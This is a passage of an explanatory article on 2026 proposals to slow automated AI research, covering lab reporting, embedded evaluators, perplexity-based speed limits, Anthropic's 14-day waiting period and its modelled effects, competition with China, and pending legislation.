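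Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of benefits and risks appears. For example, a government could pass a law now that takes effect only if AI progress exceeds a certain rate. Most of the delay would then happen before the emergency, but officials would need a reliable way to tell when progress had exceeded that rate.

### Seeing inside the laboratories

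Chan and colleagues want companies to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. Companies would also report how they decide to use research systems more widely internally, and any incidents involving those systems. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, which would show how quickly improvements feed back into research.

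Reporting works only if companies are candid. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks a company could easily satisfy reporting requirements without revealing much. He complains that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI transparency law, that is separate from the one it actually follows.

Embedded evaluators could check such reports. These are independent experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Chan and colleagues point to the inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Both have let evaluators in, but thezvi says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.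 METR's report on Anthropic also contains redactions, which are a related limitation.

### Speed limits

Ord suggests that governments or companies could limit how much AI's abilities increase each month, or require a pause whenever those abilities reach certain levels. Everyone would first have to agree on how to measure ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go beyond a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard.

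According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI's scores improved from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models, where lower is better. Perplexity in its usual form can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on a different scale. Pachocki didn't propose a first threshold, and he conceded that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through post-training.

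Amodei prefers to slow the feedback loop directly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes a law requiring companies to wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day waiting period, with exemptions for safety and security work.

A waiting period in each round of AI improvement matters most when the rounds are short. A 14-day wait would lengthen a three-month round by about 15%, but it would double the length of a two-week round. It would do little at today's pace, but it could prevent the most extreme acceleration.

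Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay superintelligence by much less than he has said he wants. In his September essay, he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests his proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

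Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a takeoff might last six more generations of models. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

A longer delay would help only if researchers used it well. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about deception or cyberattacks from models too weak to carry them out. He considers today's models far more informative. His case for an extra year therefore assumes that lessons from today's systems will still apply to much more capable ones.

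Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says it continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so the delay to its overall progress is probably shorter. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date or can check when training begins. But Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and a false statement to them could have had legal consequences, so it probably did postpone something.

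### Competition, lost benefits and abuse

The usual objection to slowing down is that competitors won't slow down too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

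Foreign competition may be less of a danger than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy it. Limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

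These are one analyst's estimates, and they matter less if Chinese companies can learn to advance without American models. Amodei's waiting period could also backfire. If a company released a model before the wait was over, a foreign rival might be able to use it for research before the model's developer could.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI is going to speed up medical research, a four-month delay could lead to the deaths of people whom four more months of new treatments would have saved. Fewer people would die from the delay if clinical trials were the main bottleneck, because many treatments would still be waiting for trials when the AI arrived.

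A government could abuse the power to slow AI. Chan and colleagues give the example of rules that let it hold back every company except a favourite. Companies could also benefit unfairly. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its own dominance. A published limit that applies to every company leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block individual models it considers unsafe, which would require deciding case by case.

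Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every country took part.

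### What had changed by December 2026

Most of the commitments made by early December were voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic had adopted its 14-day wait. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September, encouraged similar outside scrutiny but was not legally binding. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. None of these arrangements limited how fast the industry as a whole could improve its models.

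Legislators had proposed stronger measures but not yet passed them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan had added recursive self-improvement to her FRONTIER Act as a new category of catastrophic risk. On the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become.

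Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*), which could change the prospects for federal legislation. If its lead time were as long as New York's, even a law signed that spring would not take effect until spring 2028, around OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
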